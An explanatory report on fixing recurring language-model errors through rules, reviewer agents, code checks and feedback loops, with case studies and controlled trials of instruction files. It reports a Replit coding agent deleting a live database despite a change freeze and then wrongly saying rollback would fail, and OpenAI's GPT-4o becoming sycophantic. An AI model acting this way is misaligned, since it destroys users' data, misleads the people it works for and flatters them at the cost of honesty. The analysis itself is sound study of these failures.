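# Correcting recurring language-model mistakes with rules, reviewer agents and feedback loops instead of retraining

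## How a model can be corrected without retraining

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Companies run such models as support assistants and as agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps and calls tools such as a database or a code editor. These systems often repeat a mistake after someone has corrected it. The teams that use a model often cannot retrain it to fix this, or would rather not, so they correct it from outside. They write rules for it to read, have a second model check its work, put ordinary software between the model and the customer, and set up routines that turn each failure into another rule.

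### Why a corrected mistake comes back

A model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text it reads before producing that output. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, write this as $\tau \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$. The agent's course of action, $\tau$, is a draw from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends on the weights $\theta$ and the written instructions $x$. Retraining changes $\theta$. Without retraining, a team can either edit $x$ or inspect $\tau$ before it can do harm.

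A correction typed into a conversation becomes part of the context, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a working memory. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, and a new session starts with a new context. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft. A coding agent shuts down a network client that the surrounding framework is supposed to manage, a human reviewer catches the error, and the agent repeats it in the next session.

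A model can also lose a correction partway through a conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, coding assistants replace the older part with a summary. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, simulated this with ten long programming conversations and a small open model. With the whole conversation in its context, the model correctly answered 93% of questions about earlier errors and their fixes. After three rounds of summarising, each followed by more conversation, it answered 36% correctly. The questions tested only recall, not whether the model would apply the fixes.

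### Four places to step in

Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, but its support assistant keeps quoting 30, perhaps because the old figure was in its training data or is still on a forgotten help page that the assistant retrieves. If an employee corrects the assistant in one chat, it still gives the next customer the old figure.

The correction that takes the least effort is to add a rule before the model starts work. A rule is one written instruction meant to prevent or require a kind of behaviour, such as: "The refund period is 14 days from delivery. Do not quote any other period." In a support assistant, the rule goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places in the context ahead of the user's request. A coding agent reads its rules at the start of a session from an instruction file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.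 In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic advises users to add a line when the model makes the same mistake a second time and to word it concretely enough that someone could verify it. Anthropic also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, since longer files reduce adherence, the share of occasions on which a model follows a rule that applies. Files still tend to grow past such limits. Users can also give a rule a scope, so that it loads only when the agent works on matching files. Similarly, a shop's support assistant might load the refund rule only when a conversation turns to returns. This saves space, but the rule also needs to load when a customer writes "I want my money back".

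A reviewer agent is a separate model call that checks another agent's finished draft. It is often a subagent, a helper with its own context. The shop's reviewer would need the current refund policy in that context; without it, a reviewer running on the same model that wrote the draft may well find 30 days plausible. A reviewer can reject correct work (a false rejection) or accept faulty work (a false acceptance). Evaluators summarise its performance by precision, the share of its findings that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that it finds. If 16 of 200 drafts contain the wrong period and the reviewer flags ten drafts, eight of them rightly, its precision is 80% and its recall 50%. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a violation can send the draft back for revision, and the software caps the number of revisions so that the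 two models do not go back and forth forever.

The shop could also use a deterministic check, which is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. A few lines of code would look for a day count near the word "refund" in each draft and hold back any draft where the count isn't 14. Claude Code supports such checks through hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points, such as before every commit, regardless of what the model has produced. Because the code checks only the literal text, it would let "You have a month" through and block a correct answer about an order placed before the policy changed. In programming, tests and linters (programs that flag forbidden patterns in code) work well enough to replace some written rules.

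The methods so far deal with one known error. A feedback loop collects failures or corrections and turns them into changes in later behaviour, so it also covers errors that nobody has seen yet. The loop Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe has five steps: the agent writes code, it goes through a checklist of past mistakes, a human reviews the result, accepted comments that point to a general kind of mistake become rules in the checklist file, and the next session loads the updated file. The engineer who received the comment decides whether to turn it into a rule by asking whether the mistake would plausibly recur in a different context. The file is kept in a shared repository, so colleagues review each change to it.

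In other loops, the model writes the lessons itself. Claude Code saves notes for itself based on a user's corrections. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a customer-service agent for a simulated bank writes one lesson after each case, in the form "WHEN this situation arises, THEN do that". Some systems collect such lessons in a playbook, which they read before later tasks. Having the model write the lessons saves people work, but Ray and Goyal warn that a single bad lesson can cause errors in many later tasks. They recommend recording where each lesson came from and keeping a way to roll it back.

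| Intervention | What changes | Who changes it | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A line in the system prompt or instruction file | Anyone who may edit that text | In the next session that loads it | Delete the line |
| Reviewer agent | An extra model call after the draft, with its own instructions | The developers of the application | On release; every reply then costs more and takes longer | Remove the call or edit its instructions |
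| Deterministic check | Code that each output must pass | A programmer | On release, for every output that passes through it | Revert the code |
| Feedback loop | The stock of rules, again and again | The person who received the correction, or the model | In the sessions after each new rule | Delete the bad rule; stopping the loop leaves old rules in place |

Products divide the options more finely. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes seven methods for that one agent. Five are different ways of putting text into the context, and the other two are subagents and hooks.

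### What retraining involves

To retrain its assistant, the shop would fine-tune it, which means continuing to train the existing model on additional data, in this case conversations that give the correct refund period. This would change the model's weights so that it tends to answer 14 days without a rule taking up space in the context.

Retraining a model can be cheap, but checking its abilities and safety afterwards costs more. Dennis and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on the lessons from one conversation and its continuations in about an hour and a half on a single data-centre processor, and they estimate that the full nightly procedure costs roughly $5 per user. They did not measure how the training affected the model's general abilities or safety behaviour. Tablan and colleagues, whose company develops a memory system for models with fixed weights, list three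 drawbacks of retraining: the need for training infrastructure, the risk of catastrophic forgetting (new training overwriting old abilities), and a fresh round of evaluation and safety testing for every update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which argues for updating weights after release, concedes the point about testing, since benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights and do not cover a model whose weights have changed.

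Changing a prompt is usually faster than changing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The restoration used weights that already existed, whereas a new update needs training, automated evaluations, expert testing, safety checks and a trial on a small group of users. Cursor is an exception. It trains its own coding model on interactions with its users and reports producing a new version every five hours.

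Few teams are in Cursor's position, because most rent a model and never hold its weights. Anthropic's standard interface offers no fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model that Amazon's cloud customers can fine-tune, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. It stopped access for organisations new to the service in May 2026 and for those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model in July. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A team that runs a model with openly published weights can still train it. A team can also move a file of rules to its next model, though that model may follow the rules better or worse.

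Retraining affects a model's behavior more widely than a rule does, which can help or harm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of using metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Yet during training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who prefer the original behavior. The tendency remains in the model's weights, so the instruction restrains it only in sessions that load the instruction.

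### What counts as fixed

The model reads a rule in a prompt together with everything else in the context. The rule makes some outputs more probable and others less, but it is not executed like code. In its documentation, Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that when two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one. Anthropic also notes that the same input can produce different outputs on different calls, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Fine-tuning does not remove the uncertainty. The models that Dennis and colleagues retrained answered 75% of the questions about past errors and fixes, fewer than the untrained model answered when it could read the full conversation.

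An expert system, an older kind of software, does execute its written rules. It reaches conclusions through an inference engine, which compares the conditions of each if-then rule with the facts of a case and applies the rules that match. Engineers built many of these systems in the 1970s and 1980s and corrected them much as teams now correct language models, by adding or changing a rule when an expert spotted a wrong conclusion. The records of that maintenance cover far longer periods than any yet available for prompts.

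A fix to a language model has to be judged by how often the model follows the correction. Zhou and colleagues took corrections that users had given to real coding agents and tested six models on 19 tasks to which those corrections applied. The models satisfied 31.6% of the users' requirements with no rules, 55.0% with every rule in the context, and 70.1% with rules limited to their proper scope and backed by checks. Because models sometimes do the right thing unprompted, the written rules alone added only about 23 percentage points. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) report 95% compliance on their own benchmark when their system inserts a rule at the moment the relevant decision comes up, compared with 55% when it retrieves rules that look related. For the shop, 95% adherence would still mean 50 wrong answers in every thousand conversations about refunds. Even a hundred conversations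 without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, if errors occur independently.

Rules can reduce recurrence without much improving overall task success, so it matters which one is measured. Recurrence is how often a mistake returns after a rule against it has been added, which is what the shop measures when it counts wrong refund periods. Task success is whether the customer's problem got solved. On one benchmark, Zhou and colleagues' system cut GPT-5.6 Sol's violations of user preferences from 100% to 39%, while its task score rose only from 77.8 to 78.5. Someone who saw only the task score would conclude that the rules did nothing, while the drop in violations alone might lead them to expect a much better agent.

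The remaining outcome is regression, the loss of correct behaviour caused by a change meant to fix something else. The shop's rule against quoting any other period could lead the assistant to deny a longer period to a customer whose defective product qualifies for one. Tablan and colleagues look for such losses using the hold rate, their term for the probability that a task the agent passes on one attempt passes again on the next. It was 0.88 when the agent learned only from being told whether it had succeeded. Some of the other 12% surely failed because of ordinary variation between runs, so isolating the effect of the rules requires a comparison with an agent whose rules have not changed.

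Regressions are hard to notice because they appear in tasks unrelated to the fix. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to curb long-winded answers, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained that quality had dropped, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% loss from that instruction, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to that system prompt, which sacrifices some of the speed that makes prompt edits attractive.

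## Reports from deployed systems

### A growing rule file at Microsoft

In July 2026 two Microsoft engineers, Aggarwal and Ghalaty, reported on four weeks of running their five-step loop on a platform of more than 35 services, separate programs that together make up one product. Coding agents that all read the same instruction file wrote and reviewed code and investigated outages. One rule in that file began when a human reviewer noticed that an agent had set up a new internal network client without adding it to a security policy that lists permitted clients. The same mistake could easily happen elsewhere, so the reviewer's comment led to the rule and to item 9 on the checklist that the agent goes through before it presents its code, both of which later sessions loaded.

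The rules are ordinary text, but each has the same implicit set of fields. For this one they are:

| Field | Entry for rule R17 |
|---|---|
| Category | Architecture |
| Trigger origin | Human reviewer |
| Scope | New registrations of internal network clients |
| Constraint | Add the client to the security policy |
| Rationale | Prevents policy failures when the program runs |
| Checklist item | 9 |
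| Added | February 28, 2026 |
| Traced to | Review comment on the missing entry |

Anyone who doubts the rule can look up the comment behind it, and the checklist number shows where the agent is supposed to test for it.

The file started with five behavioural rules and grew to ten after one week, 16 after two and 18 after three, then stayed at 18 in the fourth. Meanwhile, the coding standards grew from three to more than 15, and the checklist from nothing to 15 items. Aggarwal and Ghalaty think growth slowed because the rules already covered the most common mistakes. That may be right, but the last week had only two sessions, and engineers can also tire of writing rules. The standing text totalled about 4,800 words, a third of which were one developer's personal rules. It filled less than 5% of a context of 128,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A rule added through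 one coding tool took effect immediately in the other because both tools read the same file.

Of the 18 rules, seven (39%) came from human reviewers' comments, four from automated review bots and three from failures in production, and the other four were "self-discovered". Even so, Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe the rules as the product of review feedback and argue that human validation sets them apart from lessons that a model writes for itself. Colleagues did have to approve changes to the shared file, which gives some protection whatever a rule's source.

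The team ran into one outright conflict between rules. In Microsoft's .NET framework, some objects hold a resource, such as a network connection, until the program disposes of them. Rule 1 required the agent to have every such object disposed of automatically. Rule 8 prohibited it from disposing of network clients from a shared factory, because the framework manages those. The agent could not obey both rules when it used a factory-made client. Someone noticed the conflict during a code review, and the team narrowed the scope of Rule 1. The conflict was easy to settle because it had a factual answer. Two rules that expressed different people's preferences would have been harder to reconcile.

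The automated validation at the start of each session does not catch such conflicts between rules because it checks only form, such as whether the file has all its sections and whether documents carry dates. Rule 1 required the mistake that Rule 8 forbids. If the team numbered the rules in the order it wrote them, Rule 1 may have been too broad and caused the error that the team later added Rule 8 to correct.

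### How much 74 clean exposures prove

The main result is that none of the nine tracked mistakes recurred. For each mistake, Aggarwal and Ghalaty counted every session after the one that produced its rule as an exposure, so a mistake whose rule came from the first session has ten exposures and one whose rule came from the fifth has six. The nine mistakes had 74 exposures in total.

As with the shop's hundred clean conversations, such a record only puts a ceiling on the true error rate. Suppose the agent repeats a mistake with probability $p$ on each exposure, and the exposures are independent. The chance of no recurrence in $n$ exposures is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

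$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| What counts as a chance to err | Chances | 95% upper bound on recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| All 74 exposures, pooled | 74 | 4% |
| One mistake with a rule from session 1 | 10 | 26% |
| One mistake with a rule from session 3 | 8 | 31% |
| One mistake with a rule from session 5 | 6 | 39% |
| One mistake, code-generating sessions only | at most 4 | at least 53% |

The 4% figure is too optimistic. All 74 exposures come from the same ten sessions, each counted once for every mistake that already had a rule. Those sessions share a codebase and a team, so the exposures are not 74 separate trials. In many sessions, the agent also had little opportunity to go wrong. An agent reading logs after an outage, for example, has few chances to write a faulty log call. Only four of the 11 recorded sessions involved generating code. Three involved reviewing proposed changes,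 two investigating incidents, one architecture across services and one maintenance.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group, so nobody knows how often the agent would have made these mistakes without the rules. If each mistake normally occurred in one session in ten, a single mistake would be absent from eight sessions 43% of the time by chance. All nine would be absent from all 74 exposures only 0.04% of the time, so the rules would be the likely explanation. But if each mistake normally occurred in one session in fifty, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no repeats even without the rules. The lower rate is plausible because a mistake gets a rule when someone has just seen it. The list therefore favours mistakes that happened to occur early, and some of those would have become rarer anyway.

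Aggarwal and Ghalaty also report that the agents followed specific rules more reliably than general ones, but their recurrence figures cannot support this because they recorded no violations to compare. Of the comments on 36 reviewed changes, only five concerned mechanical errors or style, while most dealt with design. Aggarwal and Ghalaty count this as a second benefit, a shift in what reviewers spend their time on, but they give no breakdown from before the rules existed. To settle the matter, they propose running one agent with the rules and one without on the same queue of tasks.

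### A length limit in Claude Code

The harm from the length limit in Claude Code is better documented than the benefit of the Microsoft rules, because Anthropic did test Claude Code with and without the rule. It wrote the rule for a new model, Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. The company addressed the length through training, the product's display and the system prompt. The line it added to the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, with no exception, and final responses to 100 words unless "the task requires more detail."

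At each step, a model reads what it wrote between earlier tool calls, so the strict cap on that text may have limited its reasoning. This is a guess, because Anthropic did not explain how the line reduced coding quality. It attributes the reduction to the line in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic found the fault by ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time. Since everything else stays the same, a difference in scores beyond ordinary variation must come from the missing line. The 3% drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but on only one evaluation. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say how large it was, so outsiders cannot tell how 3% compares with ordinary variation, although chance is less likely to explain a drop in both models.

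User complaints alone could hardly have identified the line as a cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* dates the start of the trouble to early March, but the line was in place for only four days. The earlier complaints must have had other causes, and Anthropic found two. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a caching bug that had passed code review kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. InfoQ also summarises Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from doing research first to editing first. This fits Anthropic's account but doesn't show which change caused the shift. A Reddit user reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after the announced reversal, and got better results with a hook that countered them. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's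 diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because it is one user's impression without a comparison.

Besides broad evaluations for every prompt change, Anthropic promised gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable. It also promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. The harmful length limit, which Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7, had also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. To prevent a repeat, the company added a rule to its own CLAUDE.md file that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model.

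Even with these controls, the team is not certain that its edits help. In July the programmer Simon Willison asked two of its members whether they could be completely confident that a change to the system prompt improved the product, and Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence" (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). A designated owner must now approve each change to the prompt. The team is also building tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu cited a rule that was right about 90% of the time. The prompt had told the model to always verify changes to a user interface, which is excessive when someone only wants one word replaced.

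Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut the system prompt for its most advanced models by more than 80% with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Its author, Thariq Shihipar, explains that older models needed strict rules to prevent the worst outcomes, even though the rules were sometimes wrong. One such rule was to write no comments in code by default. The new prompt instead instructs the model to match the surrounding code. Shihipar's team also found internal requests in which the system prompt, a skill file (instructions for one kind of task) and the user gave contradictory instructions. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason through the conflict.

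Older models keep the full prompt, so the cut suggests that some rules corrected mistakes that newer models no longer make. OpenAI similarly suggests that its customers revisit instructions to be concise, because its new model already writes more concisely (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). The Microsoft team, by contrast, rarely removes a rule and treats steady growth of the file as a principle. The finding that the cut caused no measurable loss is only as reliable as the evaluations behind it. These are now broader, but clean test results also preceded Anthropic's mistake in April.

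### Banning goblins

OpenAI's goblin instruction patched a habit that the model had learned in training. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. It later traced most of the mentions to the optional Nerdy personality. Based on the shares OpenAI reported, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

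The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which partly explains the mentions of goblins and gremlins. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned either creature with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but says a feedback loop spread the habit to other responses. Training rewards a playful answer that mentions a goblin, some of the model's answers become examples for further training, and the model then becomes more likely to mention goblins. Staff found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. They searched further and found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, while most uses of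 "frog" were legitimate. Mentions fell for GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The discovery came too late for GPT-5.5's training, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested that model in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction, quoted in Willison (2026), that forbids talking about the six creatures or any other animals unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. OpenAI's account doesn't include figures for how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins with and without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

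Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) did report figures for a similar ban, in a much smaller deployment. *Where the Evidence Lives* describes Lita, a companion agent that they built on an open-weight model and ran for a month with nine colleagues in Japan. In early trials the agent wrote too poetically. A one-line instruction not to sound like a poem did not fix this, so the developers wrote a list of forbidden expressions, with examples, and refined it three days later. The forbidden expressions appeared about 1% of the time in messages to users, where the list applied, and 17.4% of the time in Lita's notes about itself, where it did not.

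The comparison may overstate the ban's effect, since private notes are a different kind of text from chat messages and had a different prompt. Even so, the banned words almost disappeared from the chats, while some of the style remained. Words for sounds and other sensations, which the list did not cover, were still about twice as common as in the participants' own messages after correcting for length. One participant complained of a fixation on sound. Ellipses still appeared in 13% of Lita's replies, although the prompt forbade them. OpenAI's ban also covers "other animals or creatures", which guards against some of this because a model that avoids goblins might otherwise mention badgers instead, but it would not stop a model from being whimsical about something else.

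### A prompt patch for a flattering model

The flattering version of GPT-4o reached all users on Friday, April 25, 2025. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

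In its longer account, OpenAI blames a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, conceded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A feedback loop that writes rules carries the same risk. If a shop's support assistant collected lessons from customer ratings, it might well learn to promise refunds that the policy does not allow.

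The system prompt, which OpenAI changed as an emergency fix, may also have been part of the problem. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, who posted that the company had launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an "antidote". The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user over the course of a conversation. If that instruction caused some of the flattery, the patch worked partly by removing a bad rule.

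McLaughlin's explanation is compatible with OpenAI's account of the training, but nobody outside the company can say how much each cause contributed. OpenAI gives no measurement of the prompt change's effect, and it began restoring the old model the next day, which left little time to observe what the prompt change did on its own. The rollback suggests that OpenAI did not consider the prompt change a sufficient fix.

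### A freeze that the agent could break

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr says the agent's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

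When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated the explanation that it had panicked in response to empty query results. Such generated text is poor evidence of what led to the command. The Stack doubts that a hastily built test project counts as a production system. It also points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the eleven warnings were still in the model's context when it ran the command, or had been left out of a summary of the long conversation.

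Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. His main remedy was to change which data the agent could access. Replit apps had used a single database for both development and live data, which SaaStr says it had not realised. Replit began to give each app separate databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent connects to the development database and, for most apps, can view live data only through a read-only copy. A command to delete records through that copy fails regardless of the instructions in the model's context or how the model interprets them.

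The false statement about recovery had a different cause. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, so Replit gave it access. Adding text to the model's context was a sensible correction because the model had lacked information. Replit was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code, but SaaStr saw no way to enforce a true freeze once the agent was allowed to edit.

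### Which cases become public

Each case was published partly because of how it turned out. Aggarwal and Ghalaty had a success to report. Anthropic and OpenAI were explaining faults that users or employees had already noticed, and Lemkin was posting about his project as it went wrong. A team whose rules made no difference has little reason to write a paper about them, and a company may never look for a bad prompt line that draws no complaints. Counting the published successes and failures therefore wouldn't show how often rules work. A single case can still show that something is possible. Anthropic's ablation, for instance, is good evidence that one plausible prompt line can lower coding performance even after weeks of tests found no problem.

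Similar selection occurs within a single organisation's records. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen specialised AI agents, which load their rules from shared documents. The owners had other AI workers search about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 for mistakes that had been caught, and they found roughly 1,900. In about 91% of these, the relevant rule and its explanation were already in the agent's context. A rule was missing in less than 3%. The business concluded that a team should first count where its failures come from instead of writing another rule by default.

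That 91% is a share of the mistakes, not the rate at which rules fail. Suppose a business's agents get 30 wrong out of 1,000 decisions covered by rules, and three wrong out of ten with no rule. Then 30 of the 33 mistakes, or 91%, happen with a rule in the context, although the agents followed the rules 97% of the time. This share rises as a team covers more situations with rules, even when the rules work well. Similarly, the share of mistakes in which the agent failed to recognise an applicable rule stayed near 79% across three generations of models, but the total number of mistakes could still have fallen a great deal.

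The business found a related flaw in its own analysis. It had counted 19 occasions on which agents worked out from scratch something the team already knew. A human stopped them in 14 cases and an automated check in five. Written reminders against such duplication stopped none. In a correction added after publication, the business said it had found the 19 cases by searching for messages in which a human corrected an agent. That search would miss cases where a reminder worked, because nobody would have had a reason to send a correction. An automated check, by contrast, leaves a blocked action in a log. The Microsoft figures could err in the opposite direction, because they would omit any recurrence that nobody noticed.

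Some of the calligraphers' evidence for automated checks does not depend on that count. Written warnings that the agents' web tool invents the contents of PDF files failed three times, and blocking PDF addresses then ended the problem. Another check looks for earlier work before an agent writes a new research document, but only about one in eight of its alarms is correct. The totals from the conversation search are less reliable, because the same search instructions, run weeks apart, differed by 30% to 50% in their sensitivity to failures.

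The business also tested the effect of its rules by replaying real failures 192 times across three models of different strength, with the relevant rule present or absent. For the strongest model, the rule reduced the rate of repeated mistakes from 9% to 3%. If the replays were split evenly, each model had 32 with the rule and 32 without, so the strongest model's mistakes fell from three to one.

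## Controlled trials of written rules

Several research groups have run the kind of controlled trial that the Microsoft team proposed, though with other projects' instruction files. The same agent attempts each task twice from identical copies of the code, once with the file and once without it. Using the same tasks matters because they differ so much in difficulty that comparing two different sets would mostly show which set was harder. Only tasks where the two results differ provide evidence about the file's effect, and some of those differ by chance because a model's output varies between runs. If twelve tasks passed only with the file and ten passed only without it, the net gain of two could easily be luck.

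### Instruction files and task success

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4,000 such attempts by four pairings of coding agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with the open-weight Qwen3-30B-Coder. The 300 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real problems reported in popular Python projects. The projects' developers had not written instruction files, so each agent generated them with its own recommended command.

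Popular projects are unusual and may already be in models' training data. The researchers therefore built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 138 bug fixes and new features in 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers did keep an instruction file. These files averaged 641 words. A model wrote the task descriptions and most of the tests, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. An agent passed a task if its code passed all the tests.

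| Tasks | Instruction file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Written by the model | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 48.3% |
| CTXBENCH | None | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
| CTXBENCH | Written by the model | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
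| CTXBENCH | Written by developers | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large 21% of the time. But the files may have an effect, since the p-value implies that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, which many teams would find useful. The files that models wrote lowered success slightly on both benchmarks, and chance could easily explain those differences too. The developers' files beat the models' files by about four points (p = 0.038), but that was one of four comparisons and would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

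The effect on cost is much clearer. Files written by models raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. With GPT-5.2, the average CTXBENCH task cost $0.38 without a file and $0.54 with the developers' file.

The agents spent more because they followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and used more of each project's own tools. GPT-5.2 also generated 20% more reasoning tokens with a developer-written file. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects whose files mention uv presumably rely on it, which exaggerates the difference, but agents also used uv more with a file than without one on the same tasks. Poor adherence therefore can't explain why the files didn't raise success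 rates.

Redundancy explains some of this result. Most of the files contain an overview of the code, yet agents with a file needed about as many steps to reach the first relevant part of the code as agents without one. Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted all other documentation from the projects and repeated the test without Claude Code. This time, files written by models raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. An instruction file seems to help when it gives the agent information it could not have read elsewhere.

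A rule that records a reviewer's correction often supplies that. But tests mostly check whether code works, so an agent could follow a naming convention every time without scoring higher. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' system cut violations by more than half, but the task score barely changed.

### Why another trial found savings

A month earlier, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that instruction files save time and output tokens. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The median input rose slightly, from about 116,600 to 120,600 tokens.

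They did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 results, but only to confirm that each was a real attempt at the task. An agent that finished sooner by skipping a necessary check would therefore count as more efficient.

The two trials also used different measures. Gloaguen and colleagues recorded cost and number of steps, while Lulla and colleagues recorded running time and tokens. In the Codex runs, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by about 40 to one, so cost can rise even when output and running time fall. This can't fully explain the different results, because mean input also fell by 10%, although a few very long runs dominate that mean. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, and only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. The choice of agent matters less,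 since Codex was also among the agents whose costs rose in the larger trial.

The specific instructions in a context file may matter most, since they can lead an agent to run more tests or fewer. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested one project, a compiler called opshin, whose file warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt shortened from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. These results come from only five tasks and could be due to chance (p = 0.125), though it is plausible that the warning saved time by discouraging full runs. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instructions about testing can also raise costs. When they removed the testing section from files that models had written, GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBENCH fell by about a fifth, with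 no significant change in success.

### Always loaded or read on demand

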